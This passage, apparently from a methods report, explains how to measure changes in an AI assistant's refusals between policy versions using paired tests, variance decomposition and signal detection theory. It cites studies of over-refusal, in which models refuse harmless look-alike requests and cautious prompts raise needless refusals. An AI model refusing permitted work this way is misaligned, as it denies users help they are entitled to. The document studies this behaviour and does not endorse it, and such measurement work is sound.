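In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) measured how many fewer samples are needed to compare models when they share random numbers. Very similar models needed up to 75% fewer samples for the same precision. The saving was 40% in one subject for two Llama models of different sizes, and there was essentially none for very different models. The study did not compare policy versions. A small edit to a long system prompt might resemble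 the case of very similar models, but long answers have many chances to diverge. Sharing a seed does no harm, since it doesn't change either version's refusal rate.

A fixed seed can make a null comparison useless. If serving is also fully deterministic, two runs under the same version are identical, so the comparison shows no flips. The tester might then attribute every flip between versions to the new rule, although any edit to the prompt, even an extra comma, changes the scores slightly and can change the outcome of a borderline request. The null comparison should use different seeds in its two sets of runs, or rewordings that keep the old policy's rules.

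### A paired test with 400 requests

Suppose a tester runs 400 requests once under each version, with independent draws. Version 1 refuses 60 of them and version 2 refuses 84.

| | Version 2 refuses | Version 2 complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 refuses | 44 | 16 | 60 |
| Version 1 complies | 40 | 300 | 340 |
| Total | 84 | 316 | 400 |

The standard test for such a table is McNemar's test. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains, it uses only the pairs that disagree, here the 56 flips. It excludes the 344 requests that had the same result under both versions. If the new version had no effect, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, so the tester would expect about 28 each way.

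Let $b$ be the number of requests refused only under version 2, and $c$ the number refused only under version 1. In the form that *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses to compare prompts on the same coding problems, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-16)^2}{56} = 10.3$$

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 10.3 only about 0.1% of the time. With few flips, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly, treating the direction of each flip as a fair coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 16 arising by chance is about 0.2%.

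*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of the exact test because the only question is whether a compressed or otherwise optimised model has become worse. Someone testing a policy can do the same if they only want to know whether refusals rose and they chose that question before seeing the results.

The refusal rate rose by 24 in 400, or 6 percentage points. Its standard error, with $K$ as the number of requests, is

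$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/K}}{K} = \frac{\sqrt{56 - 576/400}}{400} = 0.0185$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 2.4 to 9.6 points. If the tester had used 400 requests for version 1 and a different 400 for version 2, the same refusal rates would have given an interval of 0.7 to 11.3 points. The paired comparison is more precise because differences between easy and hard requests cancel out.

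Now suppose that a null comparison, with 400 pairs of runs under version 1, flips 42 requests, split about evenly between the two directions. The shift in the refusal rate is still real, because chance flips go both ways and would rarely leave a surplus of 24. But chance produced three-quarters as many flips in the null comparison as the comparison between versions did. About 21 requests would have gone from compliance to refusal without a new policy, roughly half the 40 that did so between versions. The tester can conclude that version 2 refuses more often, but can't attribute any particular one of those 40 changes to the policy.

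Counting flips without regard to direction would have made this effect hard to see, because a rise from 42 flips to 56 is weak evidence on its own that anything changed. The total is more useful when flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 50 requests had flipped each way, McNemar's statistic would be zero and the refusal rate unchanged, but 100 flips against 42 would show that the new version had changed which requests the assistant refuses. We would expect this pattern from an update that tightens the rules on children's medicines and relaxes those on adults'.

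The tester has to rerun each request many times to find out whether the policy affected it. For the parent's question, with true refusal rates of 30% and 60%, ten runs under each version give a difference with a standard error of 21 points, so the tester could mistake a 30-point effect for chance. Fifty runs under each version reduce the standard error to 9.5 points, which is enough. The count should exclude the run that first drew attention to the request, because the tester chose the request for having flipped in that run.

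### More requests or more repeats

McNemar's test takes one pair of runs per request. A tester who runs each of 400 requests ten times on both versions of a system can't treat the 4,000 pairs as independent, because runs of the same request share its peculiarities. It is better to average each request's ten runs on each version, then analyse the differences between the two versions' averages.

With $K$ requests, each run $R$ times under each version, the variance of the estimated average effect is

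$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\tau}) = \frac{1}{K}\left[\sigma^2_{\text{effect}} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{R}\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{effect}}$ is the variance of the true effect across requests, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single run on a request with refusal rate $p$. The second term appears twice because each version adds its own noise, assumed to be about equal for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives the same split for comparisons between models. Repeating each request shrinks only the second term, while adding more requests shrinks both.

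Suppose the effect variance is 0.04, which means that the effect typically varies by 20 points between requests, and the variance within a request is 0.10. The formula then gives these standard errors:

| Requests | Runs per request under each version | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 1 | 800 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.5 |

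Running 100 requests ten times gives the same precision as running 400 requests once, but takes 1,000 runs instead of 400. Adding requests is therefore better than adding repeats when good requests are easy to find. If only 100 are available, repeats still help, but no number of them will bring the standard error below 2 points.

That limit assumes that the 100 requests are a sample from a larger set the tester cares about. If the tester cares only about those 100, as when an operator has a fixed list of questions that the assistant must answer, the effect variance no longer contributes to the standard error. Ten repeats then give a standard error of 1.4 points. The interval is narrower, but the conclusion applies only to those 100 requests.

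A null comparison estimates one of the two variances directly. Two runs of a request disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the share of requests that flip under the same version estimates $2\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$. In the 400-request example, that share is 42/400, or 0.105. The standard error above gives a total variance of 0.136 per request. This leaves about 0.03 for real differences in the effect across requests, so chance variation within requests accounts for roughly three-quarters of the uncertainty.

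Wang also found, across many pairs of models, that randomness in the answers usually outweighed the variation between questions, and that averaging repeated answers could make a comparison much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models has to reach about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures come from tests of whether answers are correct, so they may not apply to refusals.

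Wang also offers a rule of thumb for planning. With one run per question, the variance of a paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the overall rate for one system. For a refusal rate of 15% and 400 requests, the rule gives a standard error of 1.8 points, close to the 1.85 in the worked example. An interval of plus or minus 2 points would require about 1,200 requests.

### Generalizability theory

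Besides requests and repeated runs, a test can vary in how each policy is worded and which judge is used. Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, extends the same split of variance to any number of such sources, called facets. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, describes the method's two steps. A G-study varies the facets together and estimates how much variance each one adds, alone and in combination. A D-study uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

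For a policy test with $W$ wordings of each version, and every request run under all of them, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\tau}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{effect}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{effect} \times \text{wording}}}{KW} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{KWR}$$

The wording term is divided only by the number of wordings, so adding requests doesn't reduce it. Suppose the average effect typically varies by 3 points from one wording to another, and ignore the combined term. With one wording and 400 requests, each run once, the standard error is 3.9 points instead of 2.4. Using 10,000 requests would lower it only to 3.0. Running 100 requests under four wordings takes the same 800 runs as the original test and gives a standard error of 3.4 points.

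Kishore's tutorial shows that repeated runs can give false confidence. In its simulated data, language models rate short pieces of writing. Repeated ratings with the same model and prompt agree closely, with reliability between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When the choice of model and prompt is also counted as a source of error, the reliability of a single rating falls to 0.74. Running the same setup five times raises it only to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models reach 0.88.

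*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same problem in real data when it applied the method to safety labels and ratings of political ideology. Standard errors that left out choices such as the prompt and the judge were 53% to 70% too small. In the safety data, repeated runs added less than 0.5% to the variance of the average, far less than the choice of judge. But those runs only relabelled the same saved answers, so the figure doesn't measure how much the answers themselves would have varied.

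Messing recommends a small pilot that varies every facet of the measurement, such as the prompt and the judge, followed by a main test that concentrates its runs on the facets that contributed the most variance in the pilot. In the safety data, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

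## Refusal: more willing to refuse, or better at spotting harmful requests

A paired test can establish that an assistant refuses more often under version 2 of a policy than under version 1, but a higher refusal rate has two possible explanations. The assistant may have become better at recognising harmful requests, so that it now declines some it used to answer. Or it may have become more willing to decline any request, including the parent's question about ibuprofen. Both changes make the assistant safer, but only the second denies help to users with harmless requests.

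A single accuracy score has the same weakness. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether models know when to use a tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 65% and 64%, averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that did not. Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

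### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, provides separate measures of an assistant's ability to recognise harmful requests and its willingness to refuse. A harmful request is the signal, and a refusal counts as reporting it. The hit rate $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the assistant refuses, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

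In the theory, each request presents some amount of evidence of harm, and the assistant refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold $k$. The evidence from harmless requests follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evidence from harmful requests follows a curve of the same width, centred $d'$ higher. The larger this distance, called the discriminability, the less the two curves overlap.

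Nobody observes the evidence directly, but the refusal rates reveal where the threshold lies. The function $z$ turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve: $z(p)$ is the point that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. So $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.8)$ is 0.84, $z(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.1)$ is −1.28. With the threshold at $k$, $z(FA) = -k$ and $z(H) = d' - k$, which gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = k - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

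The criterion $c$ is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold. When $c$ is 0, the assistant answers harmful requests as often as it refuses harmless ones. It leans towards answering when $c$ is positive and towards refusing when $c$ is negative.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ | $c$ | All requests refused, if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
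| Version 2 | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 20.7% |
| Version 3 | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 10.8% |

Between versions 1 and 2, the threshold moves from 1.28 to 0.84 and the curves don't move, so only the willingness to refuse has changed. Version 3 is better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Its overall refusal rate is almost the same as version 1's, so someone tracking only that rate would notice the change in version 2 but miss the improvement in version 3.

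In 10,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, version 2 refuses 10 more harmful requests than version 1 and 990 more harmless ones. An operator might still prefer version 2 if one harmful answer does more damage than 99 needless refusals. Version 3 prevents the same 10 harmful answers without refusing any more harmless requests than version 1.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate is simpler and also gives versions 1 and 2 the same score, 70 points. But the scores match only because the two thresholds lie equally far from the midpoint. If the same assistant refused 1% of harmless requests, it would refuse 42% of harmful ones, and its score would fall to 41 points with no change in $d'$.

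### An experiment with 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth used these measures to find out what system prompts change. Their 72 prompts covered eight kinds of instruction: answer directly, refuse, ask for clarification, rely on evidence, obey higher-priority instructions, treat outside text as data, give limited safe help, or process a supplied text without following it.

Each kind of prompt had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague prompt gave only a priority, such as "Avoid helping with unsafe requests." An explicit prompt added when to apply it, and the clearest prompts also included instructions for doubtful cases.

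Gupta and Tanwisuth gave ten open-weight models the same 850 requests under every prompt. Of these, 600 were harmful and 250 were harmless but looked risky. Three leading commercial models received much smaller sets. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated $d'$ and $c$ for each of the 312 combinations of model, kind of prompt and clarity.

Prompts that told the model to refuse produced the lowest average criterion, 0.30, and prompts that told it to answer produced the highest, 0.55. All 13 models differed in the same direction. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the study's average, this difference corresponds to refusing 82% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of harmless ones instead of 4%.

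Clearer prompts also made models more willing to refuse. The criterion fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with those that covered doubtful cases. Discriminability was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 for the same three types of prompt, and chance could easily produce those differences.

The kind of prompt had some effect on discriminability, which averaged 2.46 with prompts to answer directly, 2.28 with prompts to seek clarification and 2.25 with prompts to rely on evidence. Most other differences between kinds of prompt were too small to distinguish from chance, and their direction varied from model to model.

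### What partial η² measures

Gupta and Tanwisuth summarise these effects with partial η² (eta squared). For each factor, such as the kind of prompt, it compares the variation that the factor accounts for with the variation that no factor accounts for:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

$SS$ is a sum of squares, a measure of variation. The denominator leaves out the variation that the other factors explain, so the figures are not shares of one total, and for the criterion they add up to 1.42. The experiment used every combination of model, kind and clarity once, so the actual shares can be calculated from the study's test statistics.

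| | $d'$: partial η² | $d'$: share of all variation | $c$: partial η² | $c$: share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 91% | 0.942 | 91% |
| Kind of prompt | 0.080 | 0.7% | 0.286 | 2.2% |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.1% | 0.188 | 1.3% |

The kind of prompt explains about 2% of the differences in willingness to refuse, because the 13 models differ so much from one another. The 0.286 is a partial figure that leaves out the differences between models, so it doesn't mean that prompts explain 29% of the total. It is the more relevant figure for an operator who keeps the same model.

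Even in raw units, where the two effects look closer in size, the prompts affected willingness to refuse more than twice as much as discriminability. The criterion differs by 0.25 between prompts to answer and prompts to refuse, and discriminability differs by 0.21 between prompts to answer and prompts to rely on evidence. But a change of 0.25 in $c$ moves both $z(H)$ and $z(FA)$ by 0.25, while a change of 0.21 in $d'$ at a constant criterion moves each by only about 0.1.

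Models differ so much in criterion that a shift in willingness to refuse doesn't prove the policy changed, since a replacement model could also cause one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same two measures to AI agents that should sometimes decline to act. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, discriminability rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion shifted clearly towards acting. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, discriminability rose from 1.37 to 1.78, and the criterion also shifted.

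### How far the result can be trusted

The commercial models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, but the general pattern doesn't depend on these small samples. When Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on 28 requests that all 13 models had answered (20 harmless and 8 harmful), the kind of prompt still had a larger effect on the criterion (partial η² of 0.215) than on discriminability (0.060). The same was true of the ten open-weight models on all 850 requests (0.360 and 0.063).

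The figures for individual commercial models do. With one run per request, $n_H$ harmful requests and $n_F$ harmless ones, the standard error of $d'$ is approximately

$$SE(d') = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n_H\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{FA(1-FA)}{n_F\,\varphi(z(FA))^2}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve at that point. For an assistant with version 1's refusal rates, the standard error is 0.12 with 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests, but 0.63 with 8 and 20. That is three times the largest difference reported between kinds of prompt. The standard error of $c$ is always half that of $d'$, so a test can miss a change in discriminability and still detect an equally large change in willingness.

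The formulas for $d'$ and $c$ also assume that the two bell curves have the same width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights answering factual questions, and found unequal widths in every condition. The narrower curve was mostly between 0.5 and 0.85 times as wide as the other. Those curves described the models' confidence in right and wrong answers, so the result may not hold for refusals.

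If the evidence for harmful requests does vary more, a change in willingness to refuse can look like a change in discriminability. With a ratio of 0.6, an assistant that starts at version 1's rates and lowers its threshold until it refuses 20% of harmless requests will refuse 87% of harmful ones. The standard formula then gives a $d'$ of 1.95 instead of 2.12, although the curves have not moved. Measuring the hit rate at several false-alarm rates and fitting the curves' widths would correct this, but one policy version usually provides only one pair of rates.

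Another problem is that the experiment counted clarifying questions as non-refusals, so a model that responded to a harmful request by asking what the user intended was scored as a miss even though it had given no help. An assistant with version 1's rates that replaced a quarter of its refusals with questions would have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. Its $d'$ would fall from 2.12 to 1.69, even though it would still withhold help from the same requests. This may partly explain why prompts telling models to seek clarification scored low on discriminability.

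The main doubt is whether the result applies to real policies. Each experimental prompt had a single purpose, while a deployed policy combines many. A prompt that tells a model to put safety first also doesn't describe which requests are harmful, so there is little reason to expect it to help the model recognise them. The medicine rule in Anthropic's Haiku prompt describes both the requests it covers and its exception, so it could well help a model tell them apart. The experiment is good evidence about general instructions to be careful, but much weaker evidence about specific rules.

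### Harmless requests that look harmful

A test containing only harmful requests would give versions 2 and 3 the same score, 90%. Adding ordinary harmless requests, such as one for a pancake recipe, helps little because hardly any assistant refuses them. The test needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones closely enough that an assistant more willing to refuse would start refusing them.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such requests for *XSTest*, including questions about killing a Python process and building a weapon in Minecraft. They then edited these slightly to make 200 harmful counterparts, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. Without the harmful requests, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. Gupta and Tanwisuth took all their harmless requests from XSTest.

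OR-Bench applies the same idea on a larger scale, with 80,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open-weight models on it and on three other test sets. Models' refusal rate on harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often they gave harmful answers. If models differed only in their willingness to refuse, those that refused more harmless requests would have given fewer harmful answers. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B did worse on both, with 40.7% and 11.7%. This agrees with the large differences in discriminability that Gupta and Tanwisuth found between models.

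The older sets have become too easy for many current models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six commercial models on several sets of harmless look-alikes and reports that the classic ones are close to saturated, meaning the models refuse very few of the requests. If both policy versions refuse almost nothing, the test can't show which is more willing to refuse. Jordan also recorded blocks by the providers' filters separately from the models' own refusals, and a tester comparing policies should do the same.

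A model that rarely refuses harmless requests in a general test set may still refuse many in other tasks. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with several versions of a run-time policy. Under every version, the model refused none of the XSTest requests, but it refused between 72% and 89% of harmless tasks that involved tools. Some of those refusals were only statements that the model couldn't run the tools, which inflates the figures, but the difference is still large.

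To test a rule about medicines, the tester would write medicine questions that resemble the ones the assistant should refuse but that it should answer. These might ask about an adult's dose, a child's dose when the label is already in the conversation, or how to store the bottle. Such questions are harder to tell apart from ones that should be refused than everyday requests are, so the false-alarm rate on them will overstate the share of ordinary users the assistant turns away.

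### Other evidence from changed instructions

*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli et al., 2026) provides a clear case of a prompt that made a model more willing to refuse but no better at spotting harmful requests. The study compared a generic system prompt with a long one written for supportive refusals in sensitive areas such as self-harm and drugs, using the model Qwen 3.5 27B. On XSTest, the long prompt raised refusals of harmful requests from 63% to 78.5%, and refusals of harmless ones from 12.4% to 24%. These rates give a $d'$ of 1.49 with the generic prompt and 1.50 with the long one, while the criterion fell from 0.41 to −0.04.

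Although the prompt included an instruction to treat educational questions as non-sensitive, the model refused about twice as many harmless requests. With 450 requests, though, the 95% interval for the change in $d'$ extends almost 0.4 either way, so a moderate improvement or decline could have gone unnoticed.

Röttger and colleagues' results from 2023 suggest the opposite. Mistral released its 7B model without safety restrictions and later supplied a system prompt to restrain it. With that prompt, full and partial refusals rose from 36% to 96.5% on harmful requests and from 1.6% to 18.8% on harmless ones. The criterion fell from 1.25 to −0.46, but $d'$ also rose, from about 1.8 to 2.7. The model could probably already tell many of the harmful requests from the harmless ones but had no instruction to act on the difference. A prompt may therefore improve measured discriminability most in a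 model that otherwise refuses little.

Instructions to refuse less can also increase harmful answers. Khan and colleagues let a model propose edits to their run-time policy, and kept an edit only if it reduced harmful answers or needless refusals without making the other noticeably worse. They scored six proposals and kept two, both meant to reduce needless refusals. On new requests, Haiku's refusals of harmless tool tasks fell from 89% to 72%, but its harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 2.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex had refused no harmless requests to begin with, and its harmful answers rose from 5.3% to 10.7%.

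Khan and colleagues concluded that clauses meant to reduce needless refusals act as permissions. With the policy, for example, Haiku wrote persuasive false political posts that it otherwise refused to write. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In a later round with four models, removing or softening similar clauses raised every model's refusals of harmless tool tasks, by 4 to 28 points.

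Changing the system prompt hardly affects how often some systems refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried four alternative prompts on a set of biology requests. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for the two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. *RefusalBench* suggests that filters around the Claude models may make many of the decisions. Editing the prompt cannot change the threshold of a separate filter.

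Discriminability is hard to measure when a system refuses everything harmful, as the main part of that study shows. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every request about the most dangerous biological targets, but refusals of matching harmless requests rose from 33% with 4.6 to 77% with 4.7. Weidener and colleagues concluded that the newer model discriminates less well. However, the refusal rate for harmful requests was already 100% and could not rise, so a lower threshold for refusing would have been enough to produce the same figures.

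The intermediate requests, about targets with some risk, are more informative. The refusal rate for these rose from 91.5% to 96.2%. If they count as requests to refuse, $d'$ falls from 1.80 to 1.05, which supports the conclusion. The two models have different weights, so the comparison cannot show whether a policy was responsible.

### Reading a policy update

The claim that an assistant "refuses more harmful requests" covers only the hit rate, and the claim that it makes "fewer unnecessary refusals" covers only the false-alarm rate. Either result could come from a change in willingness to refuse alone. That is the more likely explanation if an update consists of general instructions to be more careful. A claim that the assistant has become better at spotting harmful requests needs support from both rates.

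It also needs a fairly large test. With XSTest's 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, $d'$ improves by 0.44 from version 1 to version 3, with a 95% interval of about ±0.43. The criterion shifts by the same amount from version 1 to version 2, but its interval is only about ±0.21. These intervals treat the two versions' errors as independent, so a paired analysis could narrow them.

The result also depends on which rules define a harmful request. For example, a test might contain 100 questions about adults' doses and 100 about children's doses, with no label in the conversation. The old policy refuses 10% of each, and the new one refuses 10% of the adults' questions and 90% of the children's. Under the old rules, all 200 questions are harmless, so the false-alarm rate has risen from 10% to 50%. Under the new rules, the children's questions should be refused, so $d'$ has risen from 0 to 2.56.

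Both calculations are correct. Scoring with the new labels measures how well the assistant follows the new rule, while scoring with the old ones measures how much help users have lost. The tester should choose the labels before the first run and must use the same ones for both versions in any one comparison. Neither $d'$ nor $c$ can show whether the policy should allow the parent to get an answer.

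## Caution and the form of answers, and errors in labelling them

In its November answer to the parent, the assistant left out the dose. It also asked for the label, offered to help read it, suggested a pharmacist, and wrote a paragraph instead of three bullet points. A new policy could cause any of these changes without affecting how often the assistant refuses. Many of them are harder to count than refusals, and errors in labelling them can make a policy appear to have an effect it doesn't have.

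### Measuring caution

A cautious answer engages with the request but holds something back or adds protection. The assistant may ask a clarifying question before it acts, answer in full but add a warning or a referral, help with only part of the request, or suggest a safer alternative.

One answer can do several of these things and also refuse, as the November answer does, so recording each feature separately, as present or absent, is better than giving each answer a single label. The judge in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment filled in a form with separate entries for an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question and a safe alternative, and then chose one main label.

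Choosing a main label requires a rule for mixed answers. Of these four, Gupta and Tanwisuth ranked safe alternatives first, followed by clarifying questions, refusals and full answers. Under that rule, the November answer would probably count as a safe alternative, while a judge with only two labels would probably call it a refusal. Two testers could therefore agree on what the answers contain and still report different refusal rates.

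The simplest measure is the share of answers with each feature. To label partial help, the judge needs a list of what a full answer would contain. For the parent's question, the list might be the dose, the interval between doses and the daily limit, and the judge records which of these appear. To label clarifying questions, the judge needs a rule about timing, because an assistant that explains how to hang a picture and then asks what the wall is made of has already answered.

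A program can count warnings if the policy prescribes their exact wording. Otherwise, someone has to interpret the text. For example, a search for "pharmacist" finds both "Please check with a pharmacist first" and "You don't need to ask a pharmacist about this".

### Measuring form

Form is easier to measure than caution, because a program can count words, headings and list items and check for required fields, such as the "Dose", "Repeat" and "Limit" lines in the September answer. These measurements need no judge and give the same result every time, provided the tester first fixes the rules, such as whether a bold line counts as a heading. The program can confirm that the "Dose" line exists, but a judge has to decide whether "Dose: see label" is useful.

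Refusals tend to be short, so they can distort measures of form such as average length. Suppose refusals are always 40 words long. Under version 1, the assistant refuses 20% of requests and its other answers average 200 words. Under version 2, it refuses 40% and its other answers average 220 words. The overall average falls from 168 words to 148, even though the other answers have become longer. The tester should also compare lengths on just the requests that the assistant answers under both versions, although this leaves out the requests it has started to refuse.

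### When limited help replaces refusal

OpenAI changed how it trains its models to handle risky requests when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned to judge the user's intent and then either answer fully or refuse. In one example, the older model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

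The new training teaches the model three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. For restricted topics, it gives a safe completion, which is general guidance without the details that could enable harm. When it can't safely help at all, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

During the later stage of training, each answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

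$$r = h \times s$$

A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal may be perfectly safe, but if its helpfulness is 0.1, its reward is also 0.1. Safe general guidance with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over the bare refusal.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each, and graded safety separately from helpfulness. The new training made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, kept safety about the same on openly malicious ones, and made the safe answers more helpful. They averaged helpfulness over safe answers only, so the two models' averages cover different sets of answers. A model could lower its average by learning to answer difficult requests safely but only in general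 terms.

A refusal count is misleading when a new policy replaces some refusals with general guidance. Suppose that under version 1 of a policy, the assistant fully answers 70 of 100 requests and refuses 30. Under version 2, it fully answers the same 70, gives general guidance on 20 and refuses 10. If the judge has only two labels and counts guidance as compliance, compliance rises from 70% to 90%, although no more users got what they asked for.

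In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with AI Watchman, their system for tracking refusals over time. Every two weeks it asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. It counted error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat" as refusals. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 1.2%.

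The models also gave summaries, removed passages, or stopped partway through a page. Dai and colleagues call these responses non-explicit refusals and exclude them from the refusal rate. When they asked GPT-4.1 another 100 times to repeat the page on abortion, it openly refused 88 times and gave a non-explicit refusal the other 12. Its refusal rate by the phrase count was therefore 88%, although it never did what the prompt asked.

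Length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Excluding those refusals would lower the two models' refusal rates from 3.9% and 1.2% to about 1.2% and 1.1%. This suggests that GPT-5 was mainly more willing to repeat long texts, and hardly more willing to repeat sensitive ones, though the estimate is rough because some refusals cited both length and content. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of a policy, because the two models have different weights.

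More recent research continues to move away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives, and its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive. A test that records only whether a system refused or complied will miss many of these changes.

### Six kinds of response

Gupta and Tanwisuth measured a wider range of behaviour in the experiment with 72 system prompts. Their judge sorted 2.4 million responses into six types: compliance, refusal, clarification, safe help, following higher-priority instructions when instructions conflict, and treating quoted or retrieved text as data instead of obeying it. The table compares how common each type was under the prompts that called for it and under all the others.

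| Type of response | Under other prompts | Under prompts asking for it | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 32.3% | 47.4% | 15.1 |
| Following higher-priority instructions | 1.32% | 9.12% | 7.8 |
| Compliance | 43.0% | 49.0% | 6.0 |
| Refusal | 15.5% | 20.8% | 5.3 |
| Safe help | 2.77% | 6.75% | 4.0 |
| Treating outside text as data | 0.23% | 0.96% | 0.7 |

When prompts asked for clarification, the clarification rate rose by almost three times as many points as the refusal rate did when prompts asked for refusal. Safe help more than doubled, though from a low base. A tester who recorded only refusals would have missed the increases in clarification and safe help.

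About three-quarters of the full set of requests tested conflicting instructions, and many of those gave the model no reason to refuse, so the small rise in refusals doesn't prove that refusal is harder to change. The figures for clarification look high, since nearly a third of responses were labelled as clarification even when the prompt asked for something else. Some of these may have been full answers that ended with a question. A later check by hand found that the judge had mislabelled answers of this kind.

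Clearer prompts had smaller effects. Compliance fell from 46.0% with the vaguest prompts to 41.0% with the most detailed, and refusal rose from 14.5% to 17.4%. Clarification stayed between 33% and 35%.

### A false effect from the judge

All these figures depend on the judge, and a policy that changes the form of answers can also change how often the judge is wrong. The judge's sensitivity $s$ is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals. Its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of other answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. If the true refusal rate is $\theta$, the measured rate is

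$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses an equivalent formula. The first term is the refusals that the judge labels correctly, and the second is the other answers that it wrongly labels as refusals.

Suppose that under both versions the assistant truly refuses 20% of requests and the judge catches 95% of refusals. Version 2 adds more hedges and warnings to its answers, and the judge mislabels some of these answers as refusals, so the judge's false-positive rate rises from 3% to 10%.

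| | Refusals caught | Other answers mislabelled | Measured refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.95 × 20% = 19% | 0.03 × 80% = 2.4% | 21.4% |
| Version 2 | 0.95 × 20% = 19% | 0.10 × 80% = 8% | 27.0% |

The measured rate rises by 5.6 points even though the assistant doesn't refuse more often. In a test of 400 requests, that is about 22 more measured refusals, close to the 24 that made the earlier paired test significant. Adding requests makes the mistake worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. A null comparison doesn't reveal the problem either, because both sets of runs use the same version, so the judge makes errors at the same rate in both.

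An imperfect judge distorts a comparison less if its error rates are the same for both versions. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 3% for both, the measured difference is on average 92% of the true one (0.95 − 0.03), so the errors slightly shrink a real effect but don't create a false one.

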